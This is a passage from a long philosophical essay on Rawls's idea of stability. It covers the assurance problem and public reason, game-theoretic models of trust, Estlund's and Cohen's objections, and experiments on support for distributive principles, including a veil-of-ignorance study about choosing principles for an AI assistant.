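Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), accepts that the consensus is liberal from the start and argues that this is not a fault. He argues against treating the overlapping consensus as a further check on principles that already have a sound justification. The check is superfluous if reasonable people are bound to support the principles, and if they might reject them, people with illiberal views could veto liberal rights. Quong therefore starts from the consensus, which he understands as an agreement among the citizens of an ideal liberal society on basic ideas, such as fair cooperation between free and equal people. He then asks what principles these citizens could justify to one another, given that their freedom will lead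 them to disagree about much else.

On this reading, political liberalism tests whether liberalism is coherent. A liberal society produces disagreement about the good life, so its coherence would be in serious doubt if it could justify its laws only to citizens who shared one view of the good life. Quong does not intend his theory to persuade someone who would punish heretics. Yalcin similarly argues that stability, for Rawls, is a question within ideal theory and does not concern how actual people maintain their allegiance to existing institutions.

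Quong's defence removes the charge of circularity, but it gives up much of what the stability test was meant to show. The founders of the town with the inheritance rule could have imagined an ideal town whose young people all accepted the rule. But we cannot tell from what ideal citizens could justify to one another whether real children, such as the miller's daughter, will grow up to resemble them. Rawls seems to have wanted to answer that question too, or he would not have needed to explain how a truce could turn into a consensus.

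### A family of liberal conceptions

The burdens of judgment affect arguments about justice as well as religion. Ruth and Daniel could agree on every basic liberty and still disagree about doctors' pay, because the evidence about incentives is complicated and they give different weight to equality. Rawls expected reasonable people to keep disagreeing about religion, so he had no good reason to expect them to agree about the difference principle.

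The first edition of *Political Liberalism* allowed that citizens might support different liberal conceptions of justice, and Rawls gave the point more importance in later writings. In a 1998 letter to his editor, he complained that many readers took the book to be about justice as fairness. He said it was about a family of reasonable liberal conceptions, of which justice as fairness was only one. All members of the family guarantee certain basic rights, liberties and opportunities, give these special priority over other aims, and ensure that all citizens have the means to make effective use of their freedoms.

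The difference principle is not on this list. Suppose Daniel favours it and so wants the pay scale that gives doctors 90 and the poorest 60. Ruth would be content with the scale that gives them 150 and 55, as long as everybody has a decent minimum, which she thinks 55 provides. Both views can belong to the family. If parliament adopts Ruth's scale, Daniel may think the law less just than it should be and still accept it as legitimate, provided its supporters sincerely believe that he, as a free and equal citizen, could reasonably accept their reasons. He will probably keep arguing for his preferred scale at the next election.

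This makes an overlapping consensus much easier to imagine, because people have to agree on less. It also means that citizens might give lasting moral support to a liberal constitution and some guaranteed minimum while most of them reject the difference principle, which Rawls, in Part Three, had expected them to embrace.

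## Whether citizens could count on one another

A person who wants to be just may still cheat if she expects others to cheat. This is the assurance problem, in which each person will do their part only if confident that enough others will.

Rawls thought that even in a well-ordered society, citizens with a sense of justice might suspect that some people were not doing their part and be tempted to stop doing theirs. He thought the whole scheme could break down if this suspicion spread.

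### How sure Ruth has to be

Let p be the probability, in Ruth's opinion, that Daniel will be just, and take the payoffs from the earlier table in which being just was part of each person's good. If she is just, she can expect 3p, since she gets 3 when he is just and nothing when he cheats. If she cheats, she can expect 2p + (1 − p), since she gets 2 when he is just and 1 when he cheats. Being just is at least as good for her when

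3p ≥ 2p + (1 − p),

which simplifies to p ≥ 1/2. She has to think Daniel at least as likely to be just as not.

Now suppose that Ruth would lose more by being the only just one, so that she would get −2 instead of 0. The condition becomes

3p − 2(1 − p) ≥ 2p + (1 − p),

or p ≥ 3/4. Ruth wants to be just as much as before, and she would gain no more by cheating a just partner. She needs more confidence only because trusting the wrong person would hurt her more.

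The same reasoning applies when she deals with strangers. Suppose she thinks 80 percent of people are just, and then a tax scandal lowers her estimate to 70 percent. If she needs to be only 50 percent sure that a stranger is just, she carries on as before. If she needs to be 75 percent sure, she starts to cheat, and so do other people who have read the same news and have as much to lose. Their cheating then seems to confirm the news, although nobody's desire to be just has weakened. Societies divided by religion or class are especially vulnerable to this, because people may fear that their opponents will use the state against them. They therefore need more confidence in people whom they probably trust less.

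Hun Chung, in *The Well-Ordered Society under Crisis* (2019), thinks philosophers have exaggerated this problem among people who are all willing to be just if others are, because one of them can go first. If Ruth is openly just, Daniel does better by being just too, so she can predict that he will be. This works for two neighbours who can watch each other and know what the other wants. But Ruth fills in her tax return without seeing anyone else's, and she may not be sure that Daniel is willing to be just if others are.

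### Arguing in shared terms

Rawls's main answer in *Political Liberalism* was "public reason". When citizens argue about the constitution or basic justice, they should offer reasons that others can accept as free and equal citizens, whatever their religion or philosophy. He called this moral duty the "duty of civility". Citizens who fulfil it give one another evidence that they accept the shared political conception.

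Suppose Hannah campaigns against a bill that would let doctors help dying patients end their lives. At a public meeting she says that life belongs to God, and Daniel wonders what other laws she would want to base on her church's teachings. She adds that relatives may pressure a sick person to agree, and that doctors cannot always tell when this happens. Daniel may still support the bill, but he has learned that Hannah thinks she owes him a reason he can weigh without sharing her faith.

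Rawls relaxed this duty over the years. At first he excluded religious reasons from such debates. He then allowed them if they strengthened public reason, and finally allowed them at any time, if sufficient public reasons followed in due course. On Weithman's reading, Hannah needs to add a public reason only if people would otherwise doubt her allegiance to the shared conception. Weithman also thinks citizens come to trust one another over many years, not mainly through what they say about any one issue.

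### Cheap talk and noise

The American philosopher Gerald Gaus objected that public reasons are "cheap talk", game theorists' term for statements that don't bind the speaker or change anyone's payoffs. Ruth could promise Daniel that she will be just. But she benefits from his being just whatever she plans to do, because she gets 3 instead of 0 if she is just and 2 instead of 1 if she cheats. She would therefore make the same promise either way, so Daniel learns nothing from it. The game theorist Robert Aumann had used this kind of argument to show that an agreement may give people no assurance even when each would want to keep it if the others did.

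Thrasher and Vallier (2013), in *The Fragility of Consensus*, argue that public reason could fail even if nobody lied:

1. Citizens will act justly only if they are confident that others accept the shared conception of justice.
2. In Rawls's theory, they get this confidence mainly by hearing one another argue in public terms.
3. Once Rawls lets religious reasons into the debate, they also hear many arguments that do not show whether the speaker accepts the shared conception. Thrasher and Vallier call this "noise".
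4. People also take cues from one another, so a misunderstanding can spread, as it does when traders sell a share only because others are selling.
5. Confidence can therefore collapse even among reasonable people.

The experiments Thrasher and Vallier cite give this argument only modest support. Talking beforehand usually made people cooperate more, though the effect shrank as the number of interactions grew. In one study, cooperation fell when players could exchange promises before every round. In laboratory markets, traders kept trading an asset after its underlying value had fallen to zero. Thrasher and Vallier admit that experiments on cheap talk tend to involve small groups with little at stake. The traders were trying to make money, so their behaviour is weak evidence about people who want to be just.

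The payoffs in their example cause another difficulty. A person who complies gets 4 if the other does too and 2 if not, while a person who doesn't comply gets 3 either way. They call not complying "risk-dominant", which normally means that it does better against someone equally likely to comply or not. But complying also averages 3 against such a person, so the two choices are equally good. The argument works only if someone who complies alone loses more, as when Ruth's 0 became −2.

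Thrasher and Vallier would rely less on talk and more on public rules. Drivers at a traffic light don't have to guess one another's intentions, because each does best by following the light as long as the others do. Courts and well-known laws can direct citizens in a similar way. Ruth then only has to expect others to follow the court's ruling, whatever their reasons.

This seems right for disputes in which people mainly want a settlement. But Thrasher and Vallier had earlier argued that citizens cannot get enough assurance from watching one another obey, since people may obey because of pressure or confusion. People may obey a court for the same reasons. A driver also has little to gain by running a red light into traffic, whereas a church that controls four-fifths of the seats in parliament might gain a great deal by ignoring a judge.

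### Impostors in office

Chung considers what happens when some people do lie. In his model, two officials can change the constitution, and each must decide whether to cooperate on a just one or try to impose her own religious or moral doctrine. One official is reasonable but doesn't know whether the other is. She values the outcome at J if both cooperate, 1 if she alone imposes her doctrine, 0 if both try to, and −S if the other imposes his on her. J is greater than 1, so she prefers mutual cooperation to imposing her doctrine. S is greater than J, so she would lose more by living under the other's doctrine than she would gain from justice. An unreasonable official always does better by refusing to cooperate.

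Let q be the probability that the other official is unreasonable, and suppose that he will cooperate if he is reasonable. Cooperating is then worth (1 − q)J − qS to her, and refusing is worth 1 − q. She will cooperate only if

q ≤ (J − 1)/(J + S − 1).

If J is 2 and S is 3, the limit is 1/4. These are Ruth's payoffs in the −2 case with 1 subtracted from each, so the limit matches the earlier result that she had to be three-quarters sure of Daniel. Because S is greater than J, the limit is always below 1/2, so cooperation can become impossible while most officials are still reasonable.

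Chung then lets the official whose motives are in doubt speak before the two officials decide whether to cooperate. If public reasons could persuade the reasonable official to cooperate, an unreasonable one would use them too, since he loses nothing by doing so. She therefore cannot tell from them which kind of person he is, and cooperation remains impossible above the limit. Chung's example is Lee Seok-ki, a South Korean lawmaker whom a court sentenced to twelve years in prison in 2014 over an alleged plot to stage a rebellion. Lee and his supporters had argued that the country's National Security Act violated freedom of thought and association. Chung thinks they used this argument to hide a wish to bring the country under North Korean rule, but a sincere liberal could have made it in the same words.

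The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the officials decide only once, cannot undo the change, and can judge one another only by what they say. Chung chose a single decision because a new constitution may be practically irrevocable. Even then, real officials usually have a record. A politician who has defended her opponents' freedom of worship for twenty years, and once lost her seat over it, has given them better evidence of her commitment than a speech would.

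Brian Kogelmann and Stephen Stich proposed in 2016 that citizens could assure one another by making an effort to learn one another's doctrines. Hannah might study Mill until she could give Daniel an argument for religious liberty that would convince a follower of Mill. Someone who only wanted power would probably not go to the trouble. Kogelmann and Stich thought this would work better in a more diverse society, because an impostor would have more to learn.

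Chung extended his model to test the proposal. There are N doctrines, and an official who doesn't know which one his colleague holds must put in N units of effort to be sure of learning it. Half that effort gives him a 50% chance. An impostor who values power at more than N will learn every doctrine, so his colleague will be no better able to recognize him. If the impostor values power at less than N, learning can work as a signal, but it may also fail because nobody expects it to convince anyone, so nobody learns.

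Even this seems too hopeful, because the model makes learning as hard for a sincere official as for an impostor. With ten doctrines and the payoffs above, Chung's solution has the sincere official give up 7.5 for the sake of justice, which is worth only 2 to him. He would do better to learn nothing, refuse to cooperate and get 0. The proposal is more plausible if sincere people find the learning easier, and they may well, since people who like their neighbours often learn a lot about them without trying.

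Chung argues in *The Instability of John Rawls's "Stability for the Right Reasons"* (2017) that even an arbitrarily small number of people who do not comply can bring down a well-ordered society if common knowledge is slightly imperfect. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Small doubts could do so much damage through a chain of reasoning. Suppose that people will play fair only if they are at least three-quarters sure that others will, and that their estimates of the number of cheats differ slightly. Anyone who thinks that more than a quarter of people are cheats will cheat too. Someone whose estimate is just under a quarter expects nearly half of the others to have higher estimates and therefore cheat, so she cheats as well. People with slightly lower estimates can reason the same way about her, and cheating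 eventually spreads to people who think there are hardly any cheats at all. But most people would probably not follow this reasoning for more than a few steps, and the spread would stop partway if people were willing to play fair when less than 50 percent sure of others.

*In Search of a Stable Consensus* defends Rawls's model on the assumption that citizens are "community-based reasoners". That assumption may hold for people who have argued together for years and know how to interpret one another's words. It is less clear that the members of two hostile churches would think of themselves as one community.

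### Several liberal conceptions

Chung's officials have only one just constitution to agree on. Rawls later accepted that citizens would support different liberal conceptions of justice, and Weithman argued that such a society needs a different kind of equilibrium. In *A Theory of Justice*, each citizen only had to choose between putting justice first and deciding case by case. Once citizens support different conceptions, she can vote for any of several, change her mind or accept a compromise. If twenty people each choose among three conceptions, there are about 3.5 billion possible combinations of votes, too many for Ruth to work out her best reply to each.

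Weithman used an idea from the economists Kaushik Basu and Jörgen Weibull, a set of choices that is "closed under rational behaviour". If everyone expects the others to choose from the set, nobody has sufficient reason to choose anything outside it. Suppose the set contains two policies that both protect the basic liberties, one giving the poorest citizens 60 units and the other 55. Daniel may vote for 55 one year to hold a coalition together, and Ruth may later decide that 60 is fairer. The law can alternate between the two policies, and the society is still stable as long as neither Daniel nor Ruth responds by voting for something outside the set, such as a state church.

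This requires less of citizens, because Ruth only has to believe that Daniel will support some liberal conception, not predict which one. But the definition applies to people who are sure that the others will stay within the set. It doesn't specify how much doubt they could bear, which was the difficulty in Ruth's original case. Weithman also concedes that the idea only names what someone still has to show, which is that citizens would want to stay within the set if others did. He suggests that they might if they strongly wanted to live with others on reciprocal terms.

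The American philosopher Joshua Cohen, in *Reflections on Democracy's Fragility*, explains how trust could break down even among people who want it. He assumes that every citizen supports some reasonable liberal conception of justice, so his argument doesn't depend on anyone pretending to. But people tend to support the conception that matches their interests, and their choice also affects what kind of democracy they want.

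Suppose Daniel's party, which favours the pay scale that gives the poorest 60, has lost three elections in a row. It now proposes proportional representation, which Daniel sincerely thinks is fairer. The doctors notice that he became keen on it only after the third defeat. Daniel, in turn, sees that most people who think the steeper scale is just would earn 150 under it. Each side can see that the other's view is reasonable, if only barely, but suspects the other of bending democracy to its own advantage. They are all willing to reciprocate, but none wants to be what Cohen calls a "sucker". Either side may then think it is entitled to break the rules because the other is already breaking them.

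Public argument may not settle these suspicions. According to *Public Reason's Chaos Theorem*, public reason is incomplete in a way that lets citizens argue for policies that suit their private interests. A doctor who cites good evidence about incentives may believe that the steeper scale is just, or he may only want the money. Daniel would hear the same argument either way.

Cohen does not think the match between people's interests and their principles proves bad faith. People shut out of good jobs may know better than others what that is like, and people who have run a business may know more about the burden of regulation. But the danger grows with inequality. Cohen draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that democracy costs the rich more in a more unequal society, because poorer voters have more to take from them. Daniel therefore has some reason to fear that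 the doctors will turn against democracy itself. Rawls had a similar worry in his later work, where he wrote that a full overlapping consensus might be out of reach if liberal conceptions encouraged deeply conflicting economic interests and no constitution could overcome the conflict.

Rawls still thought that public argument could do more than reveal what people already wanted. He believed that German political parties before Hitler had acted like pressure groups, winning benefits for their own supporters instead of making a case about justice to the whole country, and that citizens therefore never acquired a firm allegiance to shared principles. This was at most one cause of the collapse of German democracy, but it suggests something missing from Chung's model, in which talking never changes what the officials want. People who have to keep explaining to their opponents why a policy is fair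 may begin to care about its fairness.

Cohen wants citizens to go further and explain why they think others could reasonably accept their whole conception of justice. He admits that this is a lot to expect and "sounds like turning politics into philosophy". Daniel also has to see that the doctors' principles constrain them. If the doctors voted to cut their own pay because their conception of justice required it, that would probably reassure him more than anything they could say.

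## Whether lack of support counts against a principle

Suppose the parties choose a principle, then find that most people who grew up under it would never come to support it. Rawls would have them reconsider their choice. Several philosophers have objected that the principle might still be right and the people at fault.

The step from missing support to a mistaken principle needs several premises. For a principle P, the argument runs roughly like this:

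1. People who grew up under institutions that satisfied P would not come to support it.
2. They would refuse because of what P requires, not because the institutions were clumsy or the schools taught it badly.
3. Their refusal would not simply be a moral failing.
4. Some other principle would win more support and be no worse in other ways.
5. The right principle of justice must be able to win the support of people who live under it, at least when a rival could.
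6. P is therefore not the right principle of justice.

Only the first premise and part of the fourth are predictions about support. The second premise may be false for the town with the inheritance rule, since the heirs might have paid willingly if they had been given twenty years. The American philosopher David Estlund argued that the third is often false, and the Canadian philosopher G. A. Cohen rejected the fifth.

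### Rules to live by

In *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), Cohen distinguished principles of justice from the rules a society adopts to run its affairs. A town might tax houses by the number of rooms because rooms are easy to count. The rule may be sensible, but nobody thinks justice requires a man with five small rooms to pay more than a man with four large ones.

Cohen thought that Rawls's parties choose rules much as this town does. Mandle (2009) explains in *Cohen on Constructivism (Chapter 7)* that they are asking which rules to adopt for their common life. A sensible answer must consider efficiency, publicity and stability as well as justice. Cohen concluded that the parties could at best find good rules, and that their choice could not settle what justice is.

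He thought stability was a good reason to choose a rule, but not part of what makes a society just. We can say without contradiction that a society is just today and probably won't be in ten years.

Suppose doctors earn 90 and the poorest 60 under the difference principle. If there are equal numbers of each, and the doctors would do the same work for equal pay, everyone could have 75. For Cohen, the poorest have 60 instead of 75 only because the doctors hold out for more. According to *Cohen on rescuing justice from the difference principle (ch. 4)* (2009), Cohen thought Rawls should have held to the idea that morally arbitrary factors, such as talent, should not decide people's shares. Rawls could then have conceded, with regret, that human imperfections make it prudent to adopt less just rules.

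Rawls and Cohen could both vote for the scale of 90 and 60, but their dispute is not merely verbal, because they would disagree about whether Ruth, who gets 60, has a complaint. Rawls would say that nobody is treating her unjustly, while Cohen would say that she suffers an injustice that the law cannot sensibly remove, and that the doctors are partly responsible for it.

The philosopher Kyle Johannsen finds a tension in Cohen's position. Cohen had also argued that doctors who accept the difference principle should follow it in their own choices and not hold out for higher pay. Johannsen replies that if the difference principle is only a rule for running institutions, a doctor can accept it without applying it to his own career. Cohen can still criticize the doctor, but he has to appeal to a deeper principle of equality.

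### People who cannot bring themselves to comply

Estlund (2011) argued in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* that people's unwillingness to do something does not refute a requirement to do it, even if the unwillingness is part of human nature. He took no position on Cohen's broader claim that the most basic principles do not depend on facts at all.

Estlund grants that nobody is required to do what they cannot do. But he counts a person as able to do something if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. By this standard, hardly anyone can stay awake for four days. Someone who cannot bring herself to do something may still be able to do it, because the only obstacle is that she gives up.

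Estlund imagines a man called Bill who dumps his household rubbish by the side of the road. Bill has no phobia or compulsion, but he is so selfish that he cannot bring himself to take the rubbish to the dump, although he wishes he had more willpower. Estlund thinks it would be silly for Bill to claim that this frees him from the requirement not to dump it there. If Nina and then Kim make the same excuse, each should get the same answer, and the excuse would be no better if every human being made it.

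David Wiens challenged the distinction between being unable to do something and being unable to bring oneself to do it, and Estlund defended it in *Reply to Wiens* (2015). In *The Relevance of Human Nature* (2015), Southwood argues that Estlund's objection fails but gives him the materials for a different one.

Even if these critics are right, it doesn't follow that lack of support counts against a principle. Rawls's test is whether people would come to want to do what a principle requires, and people can follow a rule all their lives without wanting to. The miller's daughter, for example, could have handed over the mill and always resented it.

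### A privilege that people will not give up

Suppose a country has always reserved its senior jobs for men. Parliament opens them to women, and the schools teach that this is fair. Sixty years later, most men still cannot bring themselves to take orders from a woman and would welcome the law's repeal. When a woman becomes their manager, they resign or work so slowly that her department fails.

Cohen could accept that parliament should have moved more slowly, but he would not think that the men's behaviour made the old arrangement more just. Estlund agrees, using a similar example of men who cannot stand to be at a business meeting with a woman. The men would manage if they tried and kept trying, so their inability to support the law is a fault in them.

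It would be different if the law required managers to work a hundred hours a week, and those who believed in it kept collapsing after a year or two. They could not comply however hard they tried, and even Estlund would say they were not obligated to.

Rawls does not have to approve of excluding women. The parties choosing his principles do not know their own sex, and being shut out of senior jobs for life is surely harder to bear than having a female manager. Equal opportunity may therefore remain the best choice even though many men reject it. But Rawls's theory seems to give the men's resentment some weight, and Estlund thinks that resentment should have no weight in deciding what justice is.

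Estlund imagines that talented people naturally resent anyone less talented who is as well off as they are, and that their resentment would undermine equal institutions. Other things being equal, Rawls's parties would then have to reject equality and give talented people more. Estlund accepts that a society in this position might have good reason to make that choice, but he finds it implausible that the result would be perfect justice.

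Patrick Tomlin, whom Estlund cites, raised a similar problem about envy. If Ruth's envy of the doctors would make the difference principle unstable, the parties might choose strict equality instead. If they did, either envy has helped decide what justice is, which Rawls did not want, or the original position does not show what justice is.

Estlund notes that in *Justice as Fairness* Rawls may have counted only burdens on people's fundamental interests as free and equal citizens. That would exclude the men's resentment, since nobody has a fundamental interest in having a male manager. But the parties must make an agreement they can keep, and Estlund doubts that they could properly ignore well-established facts about what people will tolerate.

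### What a Rawlsian can reply

Rawls thought that principles of justice had the practical job of settling the competing claims of people who live together. A principle that hardly anyone would act on cannot do this. Estlund tentatively defends Rawls against Cohen in *G. A. Cohen's critique of the original position*, though with reservations.

This reply lets Cohen keep his distinction. If Rawls is asking which principles should regulate a shared life, Cohen can accept the answer and still ask what justice would require of better people. The reply also does not explain why the principles must win people's support, since police and prisons can settle claims too. Rawls has to add that free and equal people should not live under terms they keep only out of fear. That is a moral claim about how to treat people, and it does not follow from the practical role of the principles alone. Klosko, in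 *Stability, political and conception*, doubts that the distinction between inherent and imposed stability can support Weithman's use of it, and expects most readers to find Rawls's position extreme.

A Rawlsian can also argue that what people ought to do depends on what they can reasonably sustain. The political theorist Joseph Carens imagined a society in which everyone has a duty to earn as much as possible and the state divides all income equally. Donald Moon objected that a composer would be failing in this duty by continuing to write great music that nobody would pay for. Carens agreed that he had asked too much and revised the duty. Estlund is willing to accept that justice cannot be unreasonably demanding, which allows the Rawlsian to argue that people often refuse to support a principle because it is too demanding.

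But whether a demand is unreasonable is a moral question, and predicting that people will refuse does not answer it. Plato proposed that parents should give up their infants for the community to raise, and most parents would refuse. If they are right to refuse, Estlund thinks, it is because such attachment to their own children is reasonable, not because it is common. If being common were enough to excuse a trait, and people turned out to be naturally cruel, nobody would be required to stop being cruel.

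Chow reads Rawls as holding that a conception of justice is justified only if it can effectively motivate rational people to put justice first. Stability would then be part of what justifies a principle, not just a practical matter. Women's claim to equal opportunity would also depend on whether rational men could be moved by it. Estlund answers that people keep their claim to justice even if others are not disposed to give it to them.

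The most useful reply is that refusal is evidence of a burden the parties overlooked. The town's founders had not considered what it would be like to lose a mill after working there since childhood. The daughter's refusal gave them a reason to reconsider the rule. They might decide that it was too demanding for her, or that she only wanted to keep the money.

How much they learn from a refusal depends on who refuses. Suppose heirs would refuse nine times in ten if the rule was too harsh, and eight times in ten if it was fair but costly to them. Their refusal would then be only weak evidence that the rule was too harsh. If the mill-hand's son, who gained far more from the fund than he gave up, also came to hate the rule, greed would be a much less likely explanation.

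This reply concedes that the burden, rather than the lack of support, makes the principle wrong, and would do so even if everyone put up with it in silence. Lack of support is then a reason to investigate a principle, and the investigation may find nothing wrong with it.

### Acceptance and acceptability

In 1995, Habermas criticized Rawls for blurring the distinction between acceptance and acceptability when he appealed to an overlapping consensus, as Kędziora (2019) explains in *Habermas and Rawls on an Epistemic Status of the Principles of Justice*. Acceptance is a social fact, which a survey could measure. A principle is acceptable if people have good reasons to accept it, whether or not they do. Equal opportunity may be acceptable to the men who reject it, and a caste system may be unacceptable even though people in the lowest caste accept it.

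Rawls answered with his three kinds of justification, in which only the support of reasonable citizens counts. A man who wants to keep women out of senior jobs is not offering them fair terms, so his refusal to support a principle does not count against it. This view is close to Estlund's, and it requires Rawls to judge which refusals are reasonable before he can learn anything from them.

This did not satisfy Habermas, who held that a moral norm is valid only if everyone concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, the likely consequences of following it. He expected them to be convinced by reasons they could all share. In Rawls's account, Hannah completes the justification with her theology and Daniel with Mill. Habermas complained that the validity of the principles then rests on "the lucky convergence of reasonable worldviews". Kędziora agrees, and adds that a Catholic and a follower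 of Mill might accept the same principles but find, when discussing abortion, that they had understood them differently. This could well happen, but people who share all their reasons also disagree about hard cases.

In *Patterns of Justification*, Besch argues that Rawls's public justification, in one of its roles, gives actual reasonable citizens a full say. If so, even a perfectly accurate forecast of citizens' support could not complete that justification.

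Rawls's original forecast in Part Three only partly fits Habermas's distinction. It is a prediction about what people would accept, but these people would have grown up under just institutions and would know the grounds for the principles. These conditions remove some bad reasons for accepting a principle, such as belief in Plato's story about gold and iron. They do less to remove bad reasons for rejecting one, since a man can know all the arguments for equal opportunity and still reject it because he wants the job for himself. Passing the test is therefore stronger evidence for a principle's acceptability than failing it is against.

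### Agreement and truth

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz complained in 1990 that Rawls set truth aside to get agreement. Rawls called his political conception reasonable and left each citizen to decide whether it was true. Raz replied that anyone who recommends a theory of justice recommends it as true, or at least sound. If Rawls recommends his theory because it would produce a stable agreement, he must believe such agreement is valuable enough to justify the theory, and that belief must also be true.

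*Toleration and the character of pluralism* explains that Raz expected no more than toleration from people with deeply different ways of life. He still thought the state could be justified in doing more, such as supporting minority cultures, and he defended such policies by appealing to a true moral theory. On this view, people may be entitled to more than toleration even if they would support nothing beyond it.

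Rawls's defenders usually reply that the state can do without claims of truth even if citizens cannot. Hannah and Daniel can each believe in equal liberty for their own reasons, but if the government adopted Daniel's reasons, Hannah would be living under a doctrine she rejects. Schaefer and Siscoe (2020) defend Rawls on this point in *Incoherent but Reasonable*. Edenberg (2025) also defends him, arguing in *Disagreement, Public Reason, and Epistemic Abstinence* that political liberals have good reasons not to take sides on how disagreement affects the justification of people's beliefs.

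Raz and Barry thought it incoherent to believe something is true in private and set its truth aside in public. Caleb Althorpe answers that Hannah need not do this. She can be sure her religion is true and still think she lacks good enough grounds to enforce it with the state's power, because reasonable people with different experience have reached other conclusions.

This is a good answer about religion, but Rawls cannot treat every moral belief in the same way. Raz seems to be right, at least on this point, because Rawls relies on the claim that citizens should govern one another on terms that each can reasonably accept. If that claim were false, a lack of reasonable support would not matter in the way Rawls supposed.

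### What to do when support fails

How a society should respond when people don't support a principle depends on their reasons. If they refuse because the principle imposes a burden that nobody should have to bear, the society should reject it. For example, the principle of average utility might impose such a burden if it kept one person in ten in bondage, and the society should then reject it even if only those in bondage refused to support it.

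People may instead accept a principle's aim but dislike how institutions carry it out. Suppose parents want every child to have a fair start, but the government assigns children to schools by lottery, and some six-year-olds travel two hours to reach theirs. Parents will soon give false addresses. The government could keep the principle and instead spend more on the worst schools. If the cheating then stopped, the lottery rather than the principle would have been the problem.

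Education may help if people have never understood the principle, or have learned contempt for those it protects. In the country with the reserved jobs, boys could have women as head teachers and learn how their grandmothers lived under the old rule. Under Rawls's publicity condition, the lessons must not depend on lies. The government may have no decent way of changing some people's minds. Estlund writes that a society should not lock up bigots and "reeducate" them, even if this would work, but he adds that a society full of bigotry is still unjust.

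The remaining possibility is to accept a lesser justice, which Cohen thought Rawls should have said he was doing. Estlund uses an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter to explain how this can be reasonable. Professor Procrastinate has a duty to accept a book review and write it, but if he accepts, he will never write it. Perhaps he should decline, so that the editor can ask somebody else, but he still ought to do both. A society may likewise have a duty to set up certain institutions and comply with them, yet do better not to set them up if its members will not comply.

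If opening all the senior jobs to women at once would ruin the companies, Parliament might therefore open a third now and the rest over twenty years. The women who have to wait would bear the burden of this compromise, although they did nothing to make it necessary. They would still have a just complaint against the men who made it necessary.

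## Evidence on support for principles people live under, and when it counts

Nobody has grown up in a society that satisfies Rawls's principles, so nobody can check his forecast directly. Some researchers have come fairly close by asking people to choose a rule for sharing income, letting them live under it briefly, and then asking what they think of it.

### Working under a rule

The social scientists Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick in *Choosing Justice in Experimental Democracies with Production* (1990) and, at greater length, in *Choosing Justice* (1992). Nozick held that people are entitled to what they earn. If people feel this way, those who approved of redistribution behind a veil of ignorance might turn against it once it came out of their own pay.

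Groups of five people discussed four rules for distributing income without knowing what each person would earn. One was Rawls's difference principle, and another maximized average income. A third maximized the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum income, and the last maximized it while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

Most groups chose the guaranteed minimum. At the start, 57 percent of 414 people ranked it first and 10 percent ranked the difference principle first. After the discussion, about 70 percent of 409 people ranked the guaranteed minimum first and about 4 percent ranked the difference principle first. Polish researchers repeated these experiments, and their groups set higher minimums than the North American groups.

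This is awkward for Rawls because a guaranteed minimum of 50 would allow the scale that paid doctors 150 and the poorest 55, which he wanted the parties to reject. He could reply that his parties are choosing their prospects for a whole life, so they have more reason to be cautious than people choosing their pay for a few hours.

Twenty-eight groups then corrected spelling mistakes in texts by the sociologist Talcott Parsons and earned money for each mistake they found. The experimenters taxed those who earned more than the minimum and topped up the pay of those who earned less. Each group did this three times. Eighteen of the groups had chosen their own rule, and the experimenters announced a guaranteed minimum to the other ten.

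Support for the guaranteed minimum barely changed in the groups that worked under it. Of 105 people, 68 ranked it first before they started work and 66 did so at the end. Even the taxpayers were about as satisfied with it at the end as at the beginning. The larger differences were between people who had chosen their rule and people who had not. In the table, higher scores mean more satisfaction, and the last two columns give the average number of mistakes corrected by people who received money from the others.

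| | Satisfaction before work | Satisfaction after three rounds | Recipients' corrections, first round | Recipients' corrections, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group chose the rule | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.66 | 5.42 |
| The experimenters imposed it | 3.33 | 3.60 | 3.20 | 3.05 |

Frohlich and Oppenheimer concluded that taking part in the decision made people more satisfied and led the lowest earners to work harder. But their main comparison of attitudes was between eleven groups that had chosen the guaranteed minimum and ten that had it imposed on them. People who choose a rule are more likely to have liked it already, and only half of the fifty people under the imposed minimum ranked it first.

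The groups with imposed principles matter more for Rawls, because his citizens are born under their principles and never choose them. Satisfaction in these groups seems to have risen with experience, as he would have hoped. However, answers are available from only 15 people before the work and 42 after it, so the increase may just reflect different people's opinions. Unlike these groups, Rawls's citizens could also argue about their laws and vote on them.

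### Choosing first and learning one's place later

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, compared people who chose behind a veil with people who already knew their position. Across five online studies, 2,508 participants each played a game in a group of four, gathering trees for a small bonus. The other three players were computer programs, although participants in most of the studies thought they were people. Some players had fields full of trees and others had very few.

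An AI assistant would also gather trees, and each participant decided which principle it should follow. It could help the players with the worst fields, or gather as many trees as possible by helping those with the best. Some participants chose before they knew which field they would have, and others chose afterwards.

In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose to help the worst-off, with odds 2.2 to 9.3 times those of people who knew their position. Weidinger and colleagues found no clear difference in the fifth study, where they labelled the principles "A" and "B" and showed their effects only in charts.

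After the game, each participant received a new field at random and said which principle they would choose for another round. The most interesting answers came from people who had benefited from their first choice but would no longer benefit from it. In the second study, which had 890 participants, 66 percent of the people in this group who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off stuck to that choice, compared with 30 percent of those who had made the same choice knowing their position.

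The difference between 66 and 30 percent is less impressive than it looks, because somebody who knew she had a poor field and chose to help poor fields may have been thinking only of herself, which would explain why she changed her mind when she got a good one. The 66 percent is more informative, because it shows that most people kept to a principle that no longer served them. Those who had explained their choice in terms of fairness were more likely to do so. But a third gave the principle up within minutes, although the extra round was hypothetical and they would have lost nothing by keeping it. In the last two studies, choosing behind the veil made no clear difference to whether people stuck to their choice.

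These experiments bear more on the strains of commitment than on Rawls's account of moral learning, because they test whether adults keep to a judgment after finding out how it affects them. Ruth acquired her sense of justice over thirty years of living under just institutions. The people in the experiments had already grown up under other institutions, and the experiments were brief, with the basic version of the tree game taking about eleven minutes.

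For the same reason, a bad result in the laboratory would not refute Rawls. If everyone had abandoned the worst-off as soon as they received a good field, he could have said that they had not grown up under his principles.

### Taxes and opinions in existing democracies

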